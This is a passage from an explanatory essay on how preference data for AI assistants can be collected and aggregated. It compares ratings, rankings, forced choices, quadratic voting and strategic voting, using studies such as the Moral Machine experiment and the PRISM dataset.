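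Aiyer and Shao reduce this bias by replacing the logarithms with sums. They estimate the difference as (H(wins) − H(losses)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Ten wins out of ten now give an estimate of 0.59. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, so halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling them. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate, although a randomized version uses only a constant number of repeats on average.

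Even a few repeated answers per person may be hard to get. The January 2024 data from LMArena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also requires repeated answers to be independent, but someone who remembers her answer from a minute ago will probably repeat it.

The time people take to choose is another clue, since a quick answer suggests a clear preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that the average preference of anonymous respondents can be estimated from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about who gave which answer, a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much people differ in their strength of preference between two replies.

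*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps ordinary comparisons but changes how developers fit the reward model. It shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the standard fit gives less weight to people with stronger preferences because their choices are more predictable. Suppose that 70% of people gain 1 from a change and 30% lose 10. The average effect is a loss of 2.3, but with β at 1 the change wins about 51% of comparisons, so the standard fit gives it a higher reward than no change.

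Their alternative uses only which reply wins each pair. It ranks replies by average benefit if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each person who likes a reply much more than average, another likes it much less. In a simulation with AI stand-ins modeled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But preferences in the 70–30 example aren't symmetric, so this method would also favor the harmful change. It would fail the endangered minority in the medicine example for the same reason.

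Measuring strength of preference by repeated choices or response times also requires an assumption about how people compare with one another. Suppose the better reply is worth 0.2 more than the other to each of two people, but β is 10 for the first person and 2.5 for the second. The first picks the better reply 88% of the time and the second 62%. A developer who assumes that β is 5 for both will infer differences of 0.4 and 0.1, and so give the more decisive person's preference four times as much weight. Response times have a similar problem because the proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious before answering.

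### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen's result explains why measuring each person accurately isn't enough. We might know exactly how much better A is than B for someone, but only on a scale whose zero and unit we can't match to anyone else's. We could then multiply all of that person's numbers by a positive constant, or add a constant to them, without losing any information. A rule that doesn't compare people must give the same result after any such changes, even if they differ from person to person.

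Suppose the rule also satisfies independence, so that the collective order of A and B depends only on people's ratings of those two options. If someone rates A at 7 and B at 3, multiplying by 2.5 and subtracting 7.5 turns these ratings into 10 and 0, and another rescaling of this kind turns them into 7 and 6.9. The rule must give the same collective order in all these cases, so it can use only the fact that this person rates A higher. The same is true for everyone else, so the rule uses only rankings and Arrow's theorem applies.

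One solution is to assume that a one-point difference is worth the same to everyone, which makes adding ratings meaningful. Another is to stretch each person's ratings to fill the scale, which gives up independence because the result then depends on which options are listed.

### How much rescaling changes a winner

In the 51–49 example, if one point from any of the 51 people is worth k points from any of the 49, we can put everyone's ratings on the same scale by multiplying the 51 people's ratings by k.

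| k | A: decline | C: both sides | B: own view | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 6.00 | 6.43 | B |
| 1.5 | 5.36 | 7.53 | 7.20 | C |
| 6 | 21.42 | 21.30 | 14.08 | A |

B stops winning once k passes 1.28. So if the 51 people are a little more reserved in using the scale, or have slightly more at stake than their ratings show, the option with the higher average is the wrong one.

The result in the first medicine example is harder to overturn. The short reply would win only if each point from the 80 people who find the warning tedious were worth more than 2.5 points from the 20 people at risk. In the second example, where the warning alarms most people, the result would change only if each point from the 20 who want it were worth more than 40 points from the others. Developers could calculate this threshold for any two groups and publish it next to the averages, because a result that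 holds up to a factor of 40 deserves much more confidence than one that changes at 1.28.

Generous grading is less of a problem for averages. If someone adds 2 to every rating, every option's average rises by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. This holds only if that person rates every option. When people rate different options, an option can score badly because it happened to get harsh graders.

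Medians are vulnerable to generous grading even when everyone rates everything. Suppose three people rate two replies.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 4 |
| Second person | 3 | 6 |
| Third person | 6 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.67 | 4.00 |

If the third person adds 4 to both ratings, the median for X stays at 5 but the median for Y rises to 6, so Y ranks first. The means become 6.00 and 5.33, so X still leads by 0.67. Using the median requires people to agree on what a 5 is, while using the mean requires them to agree on how much a one-point difference matters.

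### How people used the scales in PRISM

PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, contains two kinds of slider answers. Participants first rated how important various attributes of an AI's replies were to them, from 0 to 100. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each reply from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed 1,396 participants' answers about seven of the attributes and their ratings of 29,347 replies.

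The importance scores bunch near the top of the scale. Helpfulness averages 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same score. Someone who has given several attributes 90 or more has little room to show that one matters much more to her than the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract each person's average from her scores and divide the results by her standard deviation.

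Like the same rescaling of willingness to pay, this adjustment removes any real differences in how much people care. If one person gives three attributes 100, 90 and 80, and another gives them 92, 90 and 88, their answers are identical after the adjustment. The first person may have much stronger priorities or may use more of the slider, and the scores alone can't show which.

The researchers compared reply ratings only within the same conversation, which removes the effect of generous and harsh grading. They tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave more credit to replies that had more of it, as measured from the text. On average they found no clear effect (0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08), and adjusting for how widely each person spread their reply ratings didn't change that conclusion. After correction for testing seven attributes, the link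 for helpfulness was statistically significant with people's original importance scores but not with the adjusted ones.

When the researchers measured attributes by how other participants perceived each model, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the attributes they prioritized (average effect 0.85, standard error 0.23). So a weak link between what people say matters and how they rate replies can come from measuring the attribute badly.

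People's ratings also reflected things they hadn't been asked about. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the other features the researchers measured. A wide gap between two ratings may therefore partly reflect length rather than how much the content matters to someone.

Developers might be able to learn what each person's ratings mean if they had enough data from that person. PRISM has a median of six conversations per participant, which was too few to estimate individual tastes well. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole population improved them by 1.11 points. A short public consultation would probably also collect too little data from each person.

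### Quadratic voting

Developers can give everyone the same budget to spend instead of correcting scales afterwards. In quadratic voting, each person receives a fixed number of credits to spend across several questions, and casting v votes on one question costs v² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, but the tenth costs 19, because nine votes cost 81 and ten cost 100. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) notes that in some versions people could also buy credits with real money.

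Because each extra vote on a question uses more credits than the last, people do best by voting in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose someone has 100 credits, has stakes in two questions in the ratio 8 to 6, and believes that an extra vote is equally likely to change either result. She does best by casting 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second, which uses 64 and 36 credits. If every vote used one credit, as in cumulative voting, she would do best by putting all 100 on the first question, and developers would learn nothing about her view on the second.

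*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) reports a theorem by Lalley and Weyl about quadratic pricing. If everyone agrees on how likely an extra vote is to change the outcome, quadratic pricing is the only rule of its type under which the vote selects the option with the greatest total benefit. In their version people buy votes with money, so how much they are willing to pay depends on their wealth as well as the strength of their preferences.

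Equal credits avoid that problem but weaken the benefit argument, because a person with 4 and 3 points at stake would cast 8 and 6 votes, the same as the person with twice as much at stake.

Each person's votes depend on how her stakes are divided among the questions, so the choice of questions can change the result. Suppose the first medicine example had a second, unrelated question on which the 20 people at risk have 3 points at stake. Everyone has 100 credits and, for simplicity, can cast fractions of a vote.

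| Stake of the 80 people on the second question | Votes for the short reply | Votes for the reply with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 253 | 192 |
| 5 points | 157 | 192 |

The warning wins only if the majority cares enough about the second question to spend its credits there. If the medicine question were the only one, everyone would spend their whole budget on it and the majority would win by 800 votes to 200. Whoever writes the list of questions therefore influences the outcome, even if everybody answers sincerely.

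Some evidence suggests that people like having a budget of points to distribute. In a survey for *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents tried ranking and cumulative voting for deciding how to spend public money. They scored cumulative voting at 7.63 out of 10 for how well it let them express their preferences, compared with 6.06 for ranking, and 75% preferred it overall. When asked about the trade-off in general, however, they leaned toward a simple method over a more accurate but complex one. This comparison supports budgets over rankings, but it doesn't test whether quadratic prices measure intensity better than an ordinary rating scale. Quadratic prices are also harder to explain than cumulative voting.

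An equal budget is easier to defend as a principle of fairness than as a measure of how strongly people feel. Many people would accept that each citizen should have the same total influence over a public assistant, whether or not they think strength of feeling can be compared between people. But that principle may give too little influence to someone with an unusual and serious need.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

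Developers can use both formats if they can merge the answers. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that learns one set of scores from both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison between the reply and an unseen neutral reply, whose score it estimates from the data. A positive rating counts as a win over the neutral reply and a negative rating as a loss, with stronger ratings counting for more.

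For the same total effort, a mixture of ratings and comparisons can beat either format alone when ordering the best items correctly matters most. Ratings take little effort and quickly separate good items from bad ones, but many good items end up at the top of the scale. Comparisons are then most useful for ordering those items. Developers could do the same by having people rate many draft replies and then compare the best few. These results come from simulated data with known correct scores, so they show that the method saves effort but not that it resolves disagreements about values.

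Better aggregation can also get more information out of ratings alone. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used some workers' answers to predict how the others' answers would be distributed. A trained model needed about 54% fewer people to reach the same accuracy as a simple method based on the observed frequencies. The reduction was about 44% when the same answers were converted to a five-point scale, and it almost disappeared with two points. Finer scales therefore contain usable information that the simple method discards. But predicting how many people will answer 10 doesn't show whether one person's 10 reflects as strong a preference as another's.

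The model that combines ratings with comparisons has the same limitation. It uses a single neutral level for all ratings, which suits one person's answers or a group with a shared standard. Developers could correct for generous and harsh grading by estimating a separate neutral level for each person, but someone who exaggerates every difference between replies would still count for more than someone who doesn't.

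## Whether forced choices reveal values or create them

Forced choices avoid the problem of people using rating scales differently, but they also make people pick an option when they have no preference or reject both. If developers treat those answers as people's values, they may train a model on views that people don't hold. The best-known dispute about this concerns self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

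The Moral Machine is an online game about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Players see what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves, and click on the outcome they prefer. In one scene, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A session has 13 scenes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

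The scenes vary nine factors: species (humans or pets), the number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car has to swerve. Several factors can change at once, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each factor changes a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the others. The chance was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Since one side always dies, that means roughly 75% for the young and 25% for the old.

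The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status. These preferences varied in strength between countries, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. But among the 492,921 players who gave personal details, dividing them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never produced two groups with opposite preferences.

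The result for age conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal to prohibit distinctions based on personal features. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, though they don't say that governments must follow public opinion. Players had no way to say directly that age or gender shouldn't count.

### When people could choose equality

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people from the United States and the United Kingdom how self-driving cars should be programmed, one feature at a time. They randomly divided the participants into two groups. The first group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The second group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

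The first group had to choose whom to save, and 87.7% chose women. The second group could choose equal treatment, and 97.9% did. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups should have held much the same views. If both percentages hold for the same population, at least 85.6% of people would save women when forced to choose but prefer equal treatment when it is an option.

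The people forced to choose weren't choosing at random, or they would have split evenly. They seem to lean toward saving women but don't want a car to act on that preference. A forced choice can therefore reveal a real inclination and still mislead anyone who reads it as a rule that people want. It also doesn't show how strong the inclination is. When gender was the only difference, a very large majority leaned toward saving women, but gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine, where players could weigh it against other factors.

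A forced choice can include equality as one of its options, so forcing people to choose isn't always the problem. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 people chose between a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people would die, and one that also considered personal features such as age and gender. The car that ignored personal features got 89.9% of the votes.

The same thing can happen with questions about chatbots. If developers ask only whether an assistant should decline to give political opinions (A) or state its own (B), the 100 respondents in the running example split 51 to 49, and the developers don't learn that all of them are fairly content with an assistant that sets out both sides (C). Developers can test for a missing option by asking the question with and without additional options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026)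 uses this design. People judge moral dilemmas either with the two original options alone or with a compromise and a reframed alternative added.

### The reply and the slider data

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), agree that the method can affect the result but defend their own. The two outcomes in each scene differed in at least two ways, so players who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If millions had ignored it, age would have had little effect on the results. They assume that people who favor equality will ignore age even when it offers an easy way to decide. The answers from Bigman and Gray's first group suggest that they may not, although that group had only one feature to go on.

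Awad and colleagues' objection to the wording is stronger. Two of Bigman and Gray's options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives "equally". Awad and colleagues point out that it could have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and gave another 843 people a more neutral third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it on the questions about gender, fitness and status. But according to Awad and colleagues, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

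They also had unpublished data from a page that players could open after the 13 scenes. The page had a slider for each factor, for example with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Leaving a slider in the middle meant treating both equally. 585,531 people moved at least one slider.

| Factors | Effect in the forced choices | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|
| Species, number of lives, age, lawfulness | Strong | Favoring one side |
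| Swerving, passengers or pedestrians, fitness, gender | Weak | Equal |
| Social status | Favored high status | Equal |

Awad and colleagues read this as support for the Moral Machine on every factor except social status. But the slider results also support Bigman and Gray on gender and fitness, where the most common answer was to treat people equally. Applying the Moral Machine's results directly would give women and fit people an advantage that many players didn't want.

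The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at a rough estimate of the player's preference from the scenes, which may have pulled her answer toward her earlier choices. The results look similar when the researchers count only sliders that people moved, but a person can move a slider and still stop near where it began. Players may also have wanted to be consistent with the 13 forced choices they had just made.

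### Spelling out what "equal" means

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal features shouldn't influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing, but an instruction to treat a man and a woman equally doesn't tell the car what to do if one of them is about to die. The researchers therefore replaced the "equal" option with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two groups. Each of 102 people answered nine questions, which combined these rules with dilemmas about gender, social status and age.

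People chose staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. The differences between dilemmas were larger. People chose an impartial rule in 89.5% of answers about gender and 73.5% of those about a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41.2% of those about a child and an elderly person.

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
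| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| A specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring gender hardly changes with the wording, but support for ignoring age falls from a majority to a minority when the option states what the car will do. The samples differ, and the last one is small, so wording may not explain the whole decline.

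Other experiments tested random choice when it could make the outcome worse. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked students to decide whether one person or two others would lose the money they had just earned, an average of €8.70 each. The students could also leave the decision to an even random draw. When the money was real, 46% chose the draw and 48% took the money from the one person. When it was hypothetical, 35% chose the draw. Each version had only about 50 decision-makers, so the difference between 46% and 35% may be due to chance.

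The students knew they would learn who had lost the money, so the draw didn't protect them from knowing what they had caused. In a separate group of 72 students, half gave their highest moral rating to someone who chose the draw. Some people also preferred a draw when lives were at stake. When a car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, 30.6% of an American sample wanted it to choose at random. When two hospital patients differed in age and chance of survival, 51.1% wanted a random choice. A pleasant word can't fully explain why people picked the draw for the car, since it could kill two people instead of one.

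According to Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that people are outraged when programmers make a car deliberately kill members of a particular social group, even if it isn't a group they favor. They were less outraged when the car killed at random.

Bigman and Gray's case is therefore strong for gender and social status, where people reject the preferences they express in forced choices. Awad and colleagues' case is stronger for lawfulness and age. Even with the more neutral third option, 53.1% of people preferred to spare those who obeyed the law. The preference for the young appears in the forced choices, the sliders and the answers to Paulo and colleagues' specific rules, though its size depends heavily on the question. Forced choices alone couldn't have shown which preferences people endorse and which they reject.

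### Rokeach, Schwartz and values for children

Values researchers have argued about forced choice for decades. In 1967, the psychologist Milton Rokeach introduced his Value Survey, which asks people to rank two lists of 18 values each. One list covers goals in life, such as freedom, and the other covers ways of behaving, such as being honest. According to Krosnick and Alwin's *Satisficing* (1987), researchers who use rankings argue that having values means making hard choices between attractive things. On this view, people who can rate each value separately will avoid those choices by calling every value important.

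The psychologist Shalom Schwartz chose ratings for the survey he introduced in 1992. People rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 for "opposed to my values" to 7 for "of supreme importance". Unlike a ranking, this scale lets them give two values the same rating or reject a value outright.

*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two formats in an experiment within the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Respondents judged 13 qualities that people might want in a child. About a third rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The others picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. An earlier version of the paper, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives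 results for 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them. Both scores in this table run from 0 to 4.

| Quality | Mean rank score | Mean rating | In the top three | "Extremely important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.12 | 3.64 | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 2.46 | 3.31 | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Obeys parents | 2.38 | 3.30 | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 1.64 | 3.00 | 16.9% | 27.0% |
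| Neat and clean | 1.48 | 2.93 | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Acts as a child should | 0.84 | 2.71 | 3.4% | 24.8% |

All 13 qualities ranked in nearly the same order under both formats, with a rank correlation of 0.966, where 1 means identical order. A developer who only wanted to know which values the public ranks highest would have learned much the same from either format.

The two formats produce very different estimates of how important the lower-ranked qualities are. Only 3.4% of parents put "acting as a child should" among their top three, but about a quarter of those who gave ratings called it extremely important. A quality that matters to many people can look negligible in a ranking because it rarely makes the top three. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a developer to use the ranking to decide which principles to leave out of a constitution.

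The two formats also produced different relationships between values. In the rankings, parents lined up along a single dimension, from those who valued self-direction, with qualities such as good sense and curiosity, to those who valued conformity, with qualities such as obedience and neatness. Parents therefore appeared to want less of one if they wanted more of the other. In the ratings, all 13 qualities were positively correlated, and parents who scored higher on self-direction also tended to score higher on conformity, with a correlation of 0.68.

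### Why rankings force negative correlations

Part of this difference comes from arithmetic. If someone moves one quality up a ranking, another has to move down. Her scores always add up to the same total, which is 26 in the survey on children, whatever she thinks about children. The total therefore has a variance of zero across respondents. Suppose there are k items, each item's scores have variance σ², and the average correlation between two different items is r. The variance of the total is then

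kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0, so r = −1/(k − 1)

| Number of items | Forced average correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 13 | −0.08 |
| 18 | −0.06 |

Ranking forces the average covariance between items to be negative. With two items, for example, raising honesty's rank lowers kindness's. Unequal item variances can change the average correlation somewhat, but the average covariance is still negative. So even if people who care more about an assistant's safety also care more about its helpfulness, rankings of a short list can make the two look opposed. A developer might then conclude that the public is split into a safety camp and a helpfulness camp, when the ranking format produced the apparent split.

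With 13 items, however, the format forces an average correlation of only −0.08. That also can't explain why obedience and neatness are at one end of the dimension and curiosity is at the other. That pattern has to come from the parents' answers.

Ratings can have the same arithmetic constraint. Researchers who use Schwartz's survey commonly subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings, to correct for people who score everything high. The adjusted ratings then add up to zero for everyone, which forces the same negative average correlation between values as a ranking does.

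### Agreement bias and identical ratings

Unadjusted ratings tend to have the reverse problem. If some people rate everything high and others give lower ratings overall, any two items will tend to rise and fall together, whatever they are about. Krosnick and Alwin attribute some of this to satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer to avoid the effort of finding the best one. In the 1980 survey, 9.8% of the people who gave ratings rated all 13 qualities the same, and only 57.9% gave the same rating to fewer than nine.

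A related habit affects approval votes. Many people agree with a statement, or answer yes to a question, whatever it says. Suppose a tenth of respondents agree with everything and the rest split evenly on whether an assistant should share political opinions. Then 55% agree that it should, and 55% agree that it shouldn't. In the consultation that produced Anthropic's public constitution, a statement that 84% of each group sincerely agreed with would have scored 0.71 and missed the cut-off of 0.723. If a tenth of each group had agreed automatically and 84% of the rest sincerely, it would have scored 0.73 and become a principle.

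Giving every option the same rating does less damage to averages, because it doesn't affect the options' order. If the same person has to rank the options instead, her answers do affect it. Krosnick and Alwin note that when a question doesn't offer "don't know", some people choose the first or last option because of its position. If 90 people split evenly between two options and ten with no opinion choose whichever comes first, the first option wins by 55 to 45. Showing the options in random order makes these answers cancel out on average, but they still add noise.

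Identical ratings may also be sincere, since all 13 qualities are good. Krosnick and Alwin tested whether careless answers had hidden a real conflict between values. They used a statistical model that separates people's general tendency to rate high from their views on self-direction and conformity, then removed people who had given many qualities the same rating.

| People included | Correlation between self-direction and conformity |
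|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.12 |
| Without those who rated all 13 the same | −0.12 |
| Without those who rated 10 or more the same | −0.35 |
| Without those who rated 8 or more the same | −0.47 |

Nothing forced these correlations to be negative, so they are good evidence that the conflict in the rankings is partly real. Krosnick and Alwin returned to the question in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* and again found that ratings resemble rankings once these people are left out.

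However, removing people who gave undifferentiated answers left fewer than 58% of respondents in the −0.47 figure, and those removed weren't a random selection. Ratings from people who hadn't finished high school had about half the variance of those from college graduates (0.32 against 0.63). A developer who discarded undifferentiated answers from a public consultation would therefore exclude less educated people more often. Interest in the subject didn't seem to make people differentiate more, since parents distinguished between the qualities no more than people without children did.

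In these studies, parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation in where they stood between self-direction and conformity when they ranked the qualities, compared with 27% when they rated them. This also favors rankings, but researchers had relied mainly on ranking data to develop the theory that these characteristics matter, so the test gives rankings an advantage.

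*The Measurement of Values for Children* reviews earlier research on Rokeach's survey. This research found that ratings predicted other outcomes slightly better than rankings and took about a third of the time. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also reports evidence that ratings are more valid.

### Best–worst choices

A best–worst question asks for only the most and least important items in a set, which takes less effort than ranking the whole set. Someone who picks the best and worst of four principles settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Researchers show her several overlapping sets and score each principle by how often she picked it as best minus how often she picked it as worst.

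The ranking question in the survey on children works in a similar way. Parents chose the top three and bottom three of 13 qualities, then the single highest and single lowest, which settled 55 of the 78 pairs. They didn't have to order the seven qualities in the middle, where many of them probably had no clear preference.

Best–worst choices avoid agreement bias because nobody can pick every principle as best. But they are still forced choices, and if everyone answers the same sets, each person's scores add up to zero, so the scores are again negatively correlated on average. Like rankings, they also don't show whether a person finds the worst principle unacceptable.

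Another compromise is to have people choose the most and least important values before they rate them. People who do this spread their ratings more widely than people who go straight to rating. This held for lists of 9 and 18 values and for scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. Schwartz's survey similarly asks people to pick their most important value and the one they most oppose before they rate the rest. A developer could use this method for a list of principles and still let people give two of them the same score.

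### Whether people repeat their moral choices

If a forced choice expresses a settled value, a person should make the same choice when asked again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions were repeated in every session with a different layout. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more. People chose the first patient 63% of the time.

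Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more common choice. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, average stability was 99% or higher for the three easy cases and 86 to 88% for the three hard ones. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59% over 20 repeats, so most people were far from guessing. But only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six cases. Across both studies, the researchers report that about 10 to 18% of answers in controversial cases changed. They cite earlier work in which 8 to 20% of people switched sides on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

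Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers, because people took longer when they went against their usual choice. In one hard case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. People were also less consistent when the two patients scored about equally on the features that seemed to matter to the person choosing. Thurstone's model of comparative judgment predicts this for close calls, and the pattern suggests that many of the inconsistent answers came from near-ties.

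Such changes can still affect a model trained on one person's answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 83% of pairs on average, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which matched on 78%. Part of the mismatch comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules matched on just 89% of pairs.

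In a large survey, many of these changes cancel out. Suppose 100 people split 51 to 49, and each has a 10% chance of answering differently the next time. The majority would flip about one time in three. With 100,000 people and the same percentages, it would almost never flip. A small panel's narrow majority on a hard moral question therefore deserves little trust, especially if training then amplifies it.

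People can often tell when they are unsure. In interviews for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), 18 of 20 people showed signs of indecision in at least one of three pairwise moral choices, and eight did so in at least two. A forced choice gives these unsure answers the same weight as firm ones. Interviewers may choose hard pairs on purpose, as they did for another study of kidney decisions, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), and easier pairs would probably produce less indecision.

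Adding "equal" as an option would only partly solve this. It suits someone indifferent, but someone torn between two serious obligations may not consider them equal, and "can't decide" would describe her better. Christiano and colleagues offered both options in their robot experiments. Developers who want to keep a forced choice could ask how sure people are, or repeat some of the questions a week later.

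Boerstler and colleagues used only forced choices, so their results don't show that people would repeat ratings more reliably. Older research on Rokeach's survey instead found that when people completed it twice, their rankings were slightly more consistent than their ratings.

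## Which formats reward exaggeration

Even people with settled views may misstate them to get a result they prefer. In the 51–49 example, sincere ratings make B (state an opinion) the winner. The 51 people who rate B at only 3 can prevent this by misstating their ratings.

| How the 51 answer | A: decline | C: both sides | B: own view | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincerely (A 7, C 6, B 3) | 3.57 | 6.00 | 6.43 | B |
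| Seven of them give A and C 10 and B 0 | 3.78 | 6.28 | 6.22 | C |
| All give A 10 and the others 0 | 5.10 | 2.94 | 4.90 | A |

The other 49 can't reverse the last result. They already give B 10 and A 0, and if they gave C 10 as well, C's mean would only reach 4.90. An approval vote ends the same way if the 51 approve only A, because A gets 51 votes and no other option can get more than 49.

When everyone answers sincerely, A wins the pairwise majority votes, B has the highest mean and C has the most approvals. When the 51 answer strategically, A wins under all three methods, so some of the difference between formats depends on people answering honestly. But at least 48 of the 51 have to exaggerate in favor of A for it to get the highest mean.

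### Why no ordinary format is immune

A person in the group of 51 likes A slightly more than C and dislikes B. If only B and C can win, she does best to approve C, rate it 10 or rank it first. If only A and C can win, she does best to withhold approval from C, rate it 0 or rank it last. Her best answer about C therefore depends on how other people answer.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that rankings can't avoid this problem. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* sets out their theorem, which applies to rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may submit any ranking, then either the same person's first choice always wins, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

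Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived his result from a more general theorem that also covers ratings and approval votes. The theorem applies to any procedure in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. If three or more outcomes are possible and nobody can dictate the outcome, some people will have no action that is best whatever the others do.

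Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, write that approval voting at least partially escapes these results. It escapes the theorem about rankings, and a strategic voter can usually move her cut-off instead of approving a worse option while rejecting a better one. But the general theorem still applies, because the best cut-off depends on how others vote.

A majority vote between just two options rewards honesty, because someone who prefers A can't gain by choosing B. Ratings reward exaggeration even with two options, since someone whose honest ratings are 7 and 6 has more influence if she reports 10 and 0.

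Choosing at random can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn rankings into probabilities. One such rule picks a respondent at random and adopts her first choice. Nobody gains by naming anything but her favorite, because her answer matters only if she is picked. A chatbot could follow this rule by declining 51% of the time and giving its opinion 49% of the time. But it would never set out both sides, which all 100 people rate at 6, and the average rating of its responses would be only 4.97.

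### Extreme ratings and withheld approvals

In a large group, each extra point a person gives an option on a 0 to 10 scale changes its chance of winning by about the same amount. If moving her rating one point up or down helps her, she usually does best to move it all the way to 10 or 0. When everyone does this, ratings are approval votes multiplied by ten and no longer show strength of preference, which was the main reason to collect them.

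Exaggeration may do the most harm to the people ratings were supposed to protect. In the first medicine example, the reply with the warning wins by 6.8 to 5.6 because 20 people badly need it. If 14 of the 80 who find the warning slightly tedious rate the short reply 10 and the one with the warning 0, the short reply wins by 6.02 to 5.96. If all 80 do so, it wins by 8 to 2, and the 20 can't counter by exaggerating too because their ratings are already 0 and 10. Averaging protects a minority with a serious need only while most of the majority answers honestly.

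With approval votes, the 80 can get the same result, but only if 21 of them withhold approval from the warning. None of them has to approve something they dislike or reject their favorite.

Approval voting rewards complete honesty when people see only two classes of options, acceptable and unacceptable, because approving an acceptable option can only take victory from an unacceptable one or from another that is just as good. The guarantee is weaker when people have more than two levels of liking. Leaving ties aside, someone who knows how everyone else will vote always has a best ballot on which she approves every option she likes better than the worst one she approves. That ballot is consistent with her order of preference, but it may not show which options she finds acceptable.

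### Burying a rival in a ranking

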